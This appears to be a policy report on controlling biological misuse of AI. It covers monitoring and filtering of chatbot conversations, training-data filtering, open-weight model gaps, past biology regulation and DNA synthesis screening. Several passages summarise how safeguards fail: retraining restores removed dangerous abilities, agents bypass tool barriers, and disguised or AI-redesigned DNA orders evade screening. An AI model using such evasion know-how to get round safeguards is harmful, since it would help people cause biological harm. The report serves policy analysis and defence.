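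Someone has to read the flagged conversations to find the malicious ones. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 835 hours, or five months of full-time work. The reader would need to know enough biology to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, and would see hundreds of innocent conversations for each malicious one. Companies with many millions of biology conversations would need a large specialist staff.

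Cutting the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few malicious conversations. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% instead of 0.5%, there would be 500 false alarms instead of 5,000. A second check on the flagged conversations can reduce the number further. Anthropic's 2026 filters work this way, with a program that needs little computing power screening everything and passing only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. But both checks may wrongly flag the same harmless conversation because it mentions a dangerous virus.

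The right threshold depends on what the company does with a flagged conversation. A company can reasonably block an answer on weak evidence, because the user loses only that answer. Closing a scientist's account requires stronger evidence, and reporting someone to the police requires much stronger evidence. If a company in this example reported every flagged conversation, the police would get about 5,000 false leads.

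Monitoring has an advantage over blocking when someone keeps trying. If a filter independently catches 95% of malicious attempts, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40%, but the chance that the company flags none of them is practically zero. A company that also investigates flagged accounts, rather than only blocking answers, will therefore probably notice a persistent user. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a method that works once is likely to work again.

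### Leaving hazardous data out of training

The other safeguards are meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. Developers can also try to keep the model from learning it by removing hazardous papers or genetic sequences from the training data. This is one of the few safeguards that remain in an open-weight model after someone downloads it.

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports encouraging results from filtering the training data of language models. The researchers removed text related to biological risks, and the models kept most of their general ability even though the filter also removed a good deal of harmless material. When the researchers then trained the filtered models on a large set of hazardous papers, the models resisted recovering the missing knowledge better than models with ordinary safeguards did.

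Results for biological AI tools are more mixed. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models reduced their hazardous abilities without much damage to their other abilities. But the effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. Chan and colleagues describe a test of ESM3, a protein model whose developers had removed sequences of concern. Researchers still recovered known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

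Developers are also experimenting with ways to make a released model harder to retrain. One method made ordinary retraining less effective at restoring dangerous abilities, but informed attackers still recovered some of them. Chan and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other safeguards.

Filtering also harms legitimate users, because a model that never learned about viruses that infect humans will be less useful to someone developing a vaccine against one. Unlike a refusal, this loss affects every user, and a company can't restore the knowledge simply by checking who someone is. It could build a separate model for approved researchers.

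### Why few known cases prove little

Companies have disclosed little about attempted biological misuse. Their public reports on malicious users mostly cover cybercrime, espionage and political influence. Anthropic's 2026 account of suspicious biological uses is an exception. It emphasizes state actors, so the people a company detects may not be the lone novices who get the most attention in the debate.

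The small number of known cases of misuse does not show that the safeguards work, because there would probably be few known cases even if the safeguards were useless. The safeguards may have stopped some people, and others may never have tried because they expected the company to notice.

Successful biological attacks were extremely rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if AI had raised the risk. In the hypothetical calculation from earlier in the report, AI raised the rate of successful attacks from one in 50 years to one in ten. The chance of three years without a successful attack is about 94% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher rate. Three such years would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk fivefold.

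Failed attempts would give faster evidence, but most are hard to detect. Someone who gets an answer, tries it in a garage and gives up may never be noticed. Someone refused by a hosted model may switch to an open-weight model, where no company monitors use. A company that finds a suspicious user often can't tell what that person intended, since a student, a novelist and an attacker might ask the same question.

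Companies could publish figures that make their monitoring easier to judge without revealing how it works. The most useful would be how many biology conversations they flagged, how many of those a human reviewed, how many accounts they closed and how many cases they referred to the authorities. An outside body could also send test requests through the ordinary service and count how many the company noticed. This would measure detection directly, whereas a count of known attackers also depends on how many attackers there are.

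OpenAI says it is unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, and the same reasoning applies to a regulator.

### How long a control on closed models lasts

Nearly all the strongest safeguards depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. A control limited to closed models therefore protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things.

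The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the gap was about three months on 3 December 2026, counting only closed models available to the public. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability.

The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

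No equally precise figure exists for biology. The closest evidence comes from the safety nonprofit SaferAI, whose findings are reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in that test but refused a third of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER, so its refusals depend heavily on the request.

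The table applies these gaps to a hypothetical closed model, released on 1 January 2027, with a new and dangerous ability in biology.

| Measure of the gap | Length | When an open-weight model would catch up |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months | Early April 2027 |
| General capability, Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months | Early May 2027 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
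| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | July to August 2027 |

Strict safeguards on the closed model would prevent uncontrolled access to the ability for three or four months if biology follows the general trend, or for about half a year if it follows cybersecurity. A government review that held back the closed model for 90 days could use up most or all of the three- or four-month gap before the model had any users.

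These dates are rough. The gap in biology may be longer or shorter than the average across many subjects, and a developer of open models might remove hazardous data or decide not to release a particular model. Running the largest open-weight models also requires expensive computers, though users may be able to rent the computers.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is largely right for any ability that open models already have. For newer abilities, a delay of a few months before open models catch up has some value, because governments and companies can use the time to test the closed models and prepare defences. Closed models also stay ahead as both kinds improve, so their safeguards continue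 to limit misuse of the most advanced abilities.

But the danger to the public depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. Anthropic first applied its stronger biological protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by ten months, the longest gap AISI measured in cybersecurity, they would have reached a similar level by March 2026. Stronger safeguards on today's closed models don't prevent people from misusing open-weight models at that level.

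### Biological AI tools with no safeguards

Safeguards are much less common among biological AI tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of them. In the survey, 95% of the leading general-purpose models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest, or roughly 17 models. The overall rate is close to the 3% found in the earlier survey of 375 biological tools.

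Testing for danger is just as rare. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were general-purpose models. Universities build the vast majority of biological tools, usually without the safety staff or budget of a large AI company.

Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the survey's information from published papers. Its staff checked every model recorded as having a safeguard, but they may have missed safeguards that the papers did not mention. Epoch AI also did not test whether any of the safeguards worked, and it warns that users can easily remove some of them.

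Most of these 1,196 tools probably need no safeguard, so a rule that covered all of them would waste a great deal of effort. A program that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein, for example, is of little use to a terrorist. The main concern is the few tools with high potential for misuse, most of which are fully open source.

Developers of biology-specific models can't simply copy the safeguards on chatbots. Only 6% of the biology-specific models with safeguards filtered requests or outputs while in use, compared with 95% of the general-purpose models with safeguards. More of the biology-specific models relied on additional training or on leaving out hazardous data.

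Safeguards built into biological tools may not stop AI agents either. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a biological tool could block agents that were helping non-experts use it, and found such barriers ineffective against today's agents. For now, preventing this use depends on the agent's own safeguards, and an agent that runs on an open-weight model may have none.

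## What self-regulation, expert review and licences have done in biology

Governments and scientists have tried self-regulation, expert review and licensing on dangerous biology that did not involve AI. Most of this experience is American, and much of it involves the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

| | Self-regulation | Expert review | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
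| Main example | Guidelines for genetic engineering, from 1976 | US reviews of research that could make germs more dangerous, from 2012 | US and Canadian permits to hold dangerous germs |
| Who has to comply | Institutions with NIH grants | Mostly scientists with federal funding | Anyone holding a germ the law covers |
| Penalty | Loss of grants | Loss of grants | Fines, prison or loss of the licence |
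| Main cost | Delays, mostly temporary | Frozen projects and unclear rules | More expensive research |
| What it missed | Companies and deliberate misuse | Projects that nobody sent for review | Approved insiders and forgotten stocks |

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous organism. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

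NIH issued guidelines on this basis in 1976, and a committee at each institution checked the work. NIH-supported institutions that do this kind of research must still comply as a condition of funding, according to NIH (2026). They must report significant violations and accidents within 30 days, and some exposures to germs immediately. Scientists shaped the rules, but a government agency could punish people who broke them, so this was only partly self-regulation.

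Known violations were rare. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of DNA before NIH certified it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an experimental gene treatment to patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding, even though he had treated the patients abroad.

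The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money, so a committee of federal officials recommended a law in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to license laboratories, and a House bill would have given the health department similar powers. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against these bills. Meanwhile, new evidence suggested that the weakened bacteria in most of the experiments were unlikely to spread outside a laboratory. Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn, and neither chamber passed a licensing law. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

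With hindsight, Congress was probably right to drop the bills. Genetic engineering has caused no known epidemic, and a licensing agency might have kept strict rules long after the evidence had changed. But the safety record is weak evidence of how well the guidelines would have contained a serious danger, because the danger turned out smaller than people had feared.

Binding rules need not drive an industry away. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research in the city, including research by companies. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

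The guidelines had two lasting gaps. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the system that followed dealt with accidents but not misuse. The guidelines were also based on technique rather than danger, so they cover harmless genetic engineering but can miss research on a deadly, unmodified germ. NIH proposed to fix this only in August 2026, after nearly 50 years. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

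### Why those rules held, and what AI lacks

In 1975 most of the people who could do these experiments worked at universities and depended on a few public funders, so NIH could reach nearly all the relevant researchers in the United States without a new law. The leading AI developers are funded by private investment and sales, and no funder has that kind of power over all of them.

Laboratories also had little to lose by waiting. Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, did not open until 1976, so a laboratory that postponed an experiment in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery but not a market. Scientists had to publish to get that credit, so they could not easily benefit from breaking the rules in secret. By contrast, an AI company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders know that it exists.

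The biggest difference may be in how the evidence developed. The biologists' precautions became less burdensome within a few years because the experiments looked safer than expected, whereas an AI company's precautions become more burdensome as models keep getting better at biology. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it.

AI companies face a believable threat of legislation, which helped self-regulation in biology in the 1970s. They also have researchers willing to set limits. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers at a conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. But Berg's group asked for restraint from people who mostly knew each other, while an appeal to AI developers would have to persuade companies in several countries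 and anyone with a downloaded model.

### The bird flu papers

Deliberate misuse became a concern for research policy after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of up to 25 voting experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The board can only give advice.

The hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and their supporters expected the results to help with surveillance and vaccines. Critics thought the teams had created the danger they were studying.

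In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. At the end of March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

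The board had some good reasons for the reversal. The altered viruses appeared less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and the board heard more about the benefits of the work. Nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. But Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The US government had helped pay for the research, so it had an interest in the outcome.

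The review also came too late. By the time the board saw the papers, the teams had made the viruses and Fouchier had described his results at a scientific conference. The board could affect how much detail other people learned, but not whether the work happened. Reviewing an AI model just before release has part of the same problem, since the developer has already spent the money and the model already exists. One advantage is that reviewers can test a finished model instead of relying on claims about what it can do.

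The Dutch government went further, telling Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and needed a licence under European law. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. His institution, Erasmus MC, challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the law exempted basic research, but lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

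The Dutch case is biology's closest precedent for licensing software, because the government claimed control over information alone. A licence can control information only before it is published, just as it can control an open-weight model only before release. Even then, a licence may change little. Dutch officials approved the export, and the full paper was published.

### Reviewing projects before they get money

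After the dispute, the US government tried to catch risky projects earlier. In March 2012 it introduced its first policy for reviewing dual-use research, and in 2014 it gave universities and other institutions their own review duties. That year a series of accidents at government laboratories, including a possible exposure of staff to anthrax, added to the pressure for tighter oversight. In October the government paused funding for certain experiments on flu and related threats. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which soon got exemptions.

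In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel of officials. The panel examined just three projects in its first few years. Few projects may have been dangerous enough to qualify, but the panel saw only those the funding agencies chose to send, and outsiders could not check what the agencies had held back.

A dispute in 2022 showed how much the requirement for extra review depended on definitions. Boston University researchers had made a hybrid of two variants of the Covid-19 virus, and critics thought the work should have gone through that review. The researchers replied that it didn't meet the definition of work that required it and that NIH had not directly funded it. If they were right, the project broke no rule even though it alarmed many people.

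In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for research that might make germs more dangerous. The replacement took more than 14 months.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States Government's policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Earlier rules mostly called for closer scrutiny of dangerous experiments, but the new policy denies them federal funding. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

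The ban covers seven kinds of result, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, and isn't limited to a short list of germs. It applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", which reviewers should weigh against any contribution to medical treatments. Projects that might produce such a result go to the national review body, which has to be satisfied that they fall outside the ban. An outright ban therefore still depends on experts to judge which projects it covers.

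The policy is better than its predecessors at catching projects that scientists don't refer for review. The review body sees scientists' statements that their proposals are harmless as well as those that admit a risk, and each year it may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the proposals declared harmless. If it audited the full 25%, a scientist who wrongly declared four proposals harmless would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit. Institutions with federal funding must also report their privately funded risky research every year. AI companies decide for themselves which of their models need the strictest safeguards, and it would be easy to borrow the idea of random checks for cases where they decide a model doesn't need them.

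Scientists complain mainly about the wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy will complicate matters rather than clarify them. One of them is the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade. He thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

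The suspension has measurably set back research. According to Huxiu, officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Those projects remain paused. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the new categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. ASM has an interest because its members do this research, but the tuberculosis projects give its warning some support.

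The suspension lasts until funding agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system is in place. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. No agency appears to have published it by early December. Scientists have therefore spent 19 months under an emergency measure while officials worked out the permanent one. If an AI rule began with a freeze, the freeze could easily last as long, and 19 months covers several generations of AI models.

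### A proposal for an independent board

All of these policies came from the executive branch, which can rewrite them at any time and also funds the research under review. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill from the Republican senator Rand Paul and the Democratic senator Gary Peters, would change both by creating an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board whose decisions would bind the funding agencies.

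The president would appoint the board's nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. Nobody who had worked for the government in the previous three years could join. Applicants would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. The board would then have 120 days to approve or refuse funding by majority vote, and it could set minimum safety and security measures for work it approved. It could also add new germs and kinds of research to its own remit, so Congress would not have to amend the law each time the science changed.

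A scientist's own experience of high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest. This rule would guard against the kind of pressure Osterholm complained of, but it could also exclude the people who best understand the experiments. A board for AI would have the same problem, since many people who know the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024), in *A Risky Review of Research*, concluded that the flaws of an earlier version of the bill outweighed its merits and warned that it would slow the life sciences. The board would be fairly cheap to run, with an authorised budget of $30 million a year according to BillTrack50, but that figure excludes the time researchers would spend applying and waiting.

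The bill has support from both parties but has made slow progress. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reports that the previous version passed the same committee by 8 to 1 but never reached a vote of the full Senate. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* lists the bill's placement on the Senate's calendar as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. It would cover only federally funded research.

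### Licences for dangerous germs in the United States

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man, fraudulently ordered plague bacteria from a laboratory supplier. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because no federal law stopped a private citizen from owning the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins, which the law calls select agents. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the controls to possession. It is now a crime to hold a select agent without registration or an exemption, regardless of who funds the work.

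The Federal Select Agent Program requires each site to register and accept inspections, and each person with access to be cleared after an FBI records check. Sites also need permission before they transfer a select agent. The program had 230 registered sites and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it carried out 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers, referred 14 matters to the FBI, and suspended or revoked no registrations.

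The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people, most commonly because they were in the country illegally. Vetting probably also deters people who expect to fail from applying. But a records check is designed to find past trouble, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a respected government scientist. After that case, officials added closer checks on the reliability of people with access to the most dangerous agents.

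The safety record is good. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. Laboratories still typically report more than 100 releases a year, which include any exposure of a worker, but nearly all are minor. The record can't show how many attacks or accidents the licence prevented, because deaths from such work were very rare before 2003 too.

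Some of the worst lapses happened at regulated laboratories. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its laboratories had for years been sending live anthrax to dozens of others in shipments that were supposed to contain only dead bacteria. The laboratory was registered and inspected, but nobody had noticed that its method of killing the bacteria was unreliable.

Some dangerous pathogens have been found outside the registration system. In 2014 government staff found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites an official count of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered sites since 2003. In January 2024 officials proposed making it mandatory to report such finds, in a draft rule reproduced by Justia (2024). Most of these stocks were probably forgotten rather than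 hidden, but a register lists only the stocks that people declare.

The best estimate of the cost to research comes from a 2010 analysis by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules tightened in 2002. The number of papers and researchers grew, despite predictions that scientists would abandon the field, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding. The licence may not be the only cause, because the government greatly increased funding at the same time, and money that arrives quickly often buys less. Even so, a licence that doubled the cost of building a biological AI tool would stop many university groups from trying.

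### Canada's broader licence

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which took full effect in December 2015, covers far more of biology. Anyone who works with a germ that can cause human disease generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, unless the germ is in the lowest risk group. The licence requirement covers common causes of food poisoning as well as Ebola, and applies to companies as well as universities. Requirements are stricter for riskier germs, and people who handle the agents most suitable for weapons need a security clearance.

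The agency oversees roughly 1,000 licences, about four times the number of registered sites in the United States, although the country has only about an eighth of the population. In the first years of the scheme, laboratories reported about 40 to 90 incidents a year in which someone was exposed to a germ or toxin. Because the law requires reporting across the whole field, officials can see which kinds of accident are common and advise laboratories on preventing them. The United States has nothing equivalent for germs that are not select agents.

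Canada's broad licence didn't prevent trouble with insiders. In 2021 its national microbiology laboratory, which had some of the strictest security in the country, dismissed two scientists. Documents released in 2024 showed that investigators had found undisclosed ties between the scientists and Chinese institutions.

Canada's grading by risk is the part of its design most useful for AI. Most biological AI tools pose little danger, so a regulator could require only registration from their developers and reserve vetting and inspection for the few dangerous ones. But Canada could sort germs into risk groups that scientists had developed over decades, and no agreed equivalent exists for AI models. A model's abilities can also change when someone retrains it or connects it to other software.

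### What carries over to software

American and Canadian licences work because germs are physical and kept in a particular place. An inspector can visit the freezer, count the vials and check who has the key. Growing more germs takes skill and equipment, and moving them carries some risk of getting caught. By contrast, anyone with enough storage can copy an AI model's weights perfectly in minutes or hours.

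| Part of the licence | A hosted model | An open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Registering sites | Practical, since few companies run the most capable models | Impractical, since copies can be anywhere |
| Vetting people | Possible for staff and for users with special access | Possible only for the developer's staff |
| Inspection | Possible, if inspectors can test the model and see internal records | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can inspect all its users |
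| Permission for transfers | Possible before the company shares or releases the weights | Too late |
| Withdrawing permission | The company can switch the model off | Existing copies still work |

A hosted model is therefore quite similar to a registered laboratory, and the select agent rules would be a reasonable starting point for regulating hosted models. The greatest difference is that the American programme vets fewer than 9,000 people, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. With that many users, individual vetting could be required only for access to the most sensitive abilities.

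The closest equivalent in biology to a licence for releasing an open-weight model is the permission a laboratory needs before it sends a pathogen elsewhere. But a pathogen goes from one registered site to another, while anyone can download a publicly released model, so a regulator would have to judge the model by what its least trustworthy user might do with it.

Applied to AI, rules that depend on public funding could reach the universities that build most biological AI tools, many of them with public money. The voluntary commitments mostly leave these developers out. A funding agency could require a risk assessment before a grantee releases a tool with high potential for misuse, without waiting for a new law. Such rules would hardly affect the large AI companies, which don't need research grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes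 the same weakness in the checks on DNA orders.

For purely computational work, the US government's July 2026 policy provides only for monitoring, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A scientist with federal funding can therefore generally build a model that could design a dangerous germ without the review needed to make the germ itself.

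## DNA synthesis: from voluntary screening to calls for law

For about twenty years, companies that make DNA and RNA to order have tried to keep dangerous material from customers who might misuse it, mostly without a law requiring it, and many of the careful companies now want one. Their industry is the closest existing test of voluntary control over biological misuse. As with AI models, nearly every customer is honest, a very few could do great harm, and sellers in many countries compete on price and speed.

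### Why an order is a good place to check

A genetic sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA, and laboratories often pay a specialist company to do that. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this step the key chokepoint for catching misuse. The step became a public concern in 2002, when scientists in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one of them meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make weapons "without needing the real thing".

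Checking orders also works whichever AI model the customer used. An AI company's filters don't stop someone using an open-weight model, but that person may still have to buy the DNA.

A seller that screens compares each DNA sequence ordered with databases of dangerous germs and toxins and checks who is buying. A match alone proves little, because vaccine developers also order such sequences and harmless germs share many genes with dangerous relatives. An expert therefore has to review the match and decide whether to accept the order, ask the customer more questions or refuse.

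Five companies agreed on a common screening method in November 2009, when they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members ask customers for their institution and contact details and check names against government lists. They supply sequences from regulated germs and toxins only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and they keep records for eight years. An earlier consortium, founded in 2006, relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

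The companies were partly trying to prevent bad legislation. A 2004 law against making smallpox virus defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably covered the one used in the vaccine, and sellers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. The US government issued its own screening guidance in 2010 but kept it voluntary. Officials thought they could update guidance more easily than a law, and guidance didn't require a new regulator. A seller could ignore both the consortium and the guidance without breaking the law.

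### What it costs to be careful

The most expensive part of screening is the expert's time. As DNA became cheaper, that time took up a larger share of the price. For example, if an expert review costs the seller $50, that is 5% of a $1,000 order but 50% of a $100 order. Review also makes the customer wait longer, and the customer may have to explain confidential research to a supplier.

In 2009 this pressure nearly lowered the industry's standards. A group of mostly German companies had drafted a code that required expert review. Two of the largest sellers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but missed more. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two sellers withdrew the plan within months. Both then helped found the consortium, whose rules require an expert to review possible matches.

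The industry therefore resisted a cheaper standard when the argument was public. But the consortium can't make companies outside it pay for screening. NTI points out that the White House, in the preamble to its newest screening policy, acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Unlike a nuclear utility with a poor INPO rating, a DNA seller that skips screening saves money unless something goes wrong.

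Free software has reduced part of the cost of screening. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so customers don't have to reveal their designs. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers a free, open-source screening program. With either tool, someone still has to call the customer about a flagged order and decide whether the explanation makes sense.

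### How well voluntary screening has worked

A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, cited by Epstein and colleagues, found that voluntary compliance with the US screening guidance was "pervasive". By 2024 major DNA sellers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent, according to Mehta and Hopkins. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

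That last figure probably overstates the problem. Some sellers may screen without advertising it, and a count of companies gives a tiny firm the same weight as the largest. But an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't screen, so screening by most of the market is less reassuring than it would be for most of an industry to meet pollution or product quality standards.

Test orders show whether screening works. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name and a London home address to buy a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome. Many sellers did not screen such short pieces at the time. The story embarrassed the industry, and seven companies formed the first consortium that summer.

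A much larger test, published in 2024, was more worrying. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them. The team had disguised the orders, so the result doesn't show how many sellers would have missed an ordinary order, but screening meant to stop terrorists has to catch disguised orders too. Esvelt also helped to found SecureDNA, which gives him an interest in showing that other screening systems fall short.

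In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that screening programs missed many AI-designed variants of known harmful proteins. The team had designed tens of thousands of variants and run the corresponding sequences through four programs. It warned the software's developers and government officials before publishing, and the developers released patches. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team tested sequences only on a computer, so the study could not show how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

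This repair is probably the best argument for leaving screening to the industry. Competing developers fixed a serious flaw without waiting for a regulator, and the researchers arranged for IBBIS to share sensitive details only with people it had vetted, which nobody had managed for the bird flu papers in 2012. But the repair helps only where a seller installs it, so it does nothing about sellers that don't screen at all.

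### Rules tied to federal money

A US government advisory board recommended common screening standards in 2006 and wanted federally funded scientists to buy only from sellers that followed them. The government did not adopt that idea until April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the resulting rule, which applied to DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding had to use sellers that met the government's standards, though officials relied mainly on sellers' own declarations of compliance.

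The framework was due to take effect in two stages, in April 2025 and October 2026, with the second stage extending checks to shorter sequences. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research requiring officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. During that time, sellers and universities did not know which standards would apply, although the administration and its critics agreed that screening was a good idea.

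The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. It still works through federal funding, but it requires much stronger proof of compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify the organisations that do the screening and run surprise tests on them. Sellers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

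The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy said, roughly, that screening has moved from voluntary to verified, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*. Endy considers this real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. The requirements do not take full effect until October 2027.

A funding rule can also affect orders from other customers, because a seller that wants federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign sellers have a reason to comply too. But a company that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has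 no federal funding. The May 2025 order also asked for a plan to cover that research, but the new policy only encourages sellers to screen all orders.

### The bills in Congress and the European proposal

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover private customers as well. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States.

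Sellers would have to screen sequences and customers. They would also send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, since no single seller can see everything a customer buys. Auditors would check compliance and run adversarial tests at random intervals. A seller that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. To limit the burden, the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let sellers offer a faster process to universities with good records.

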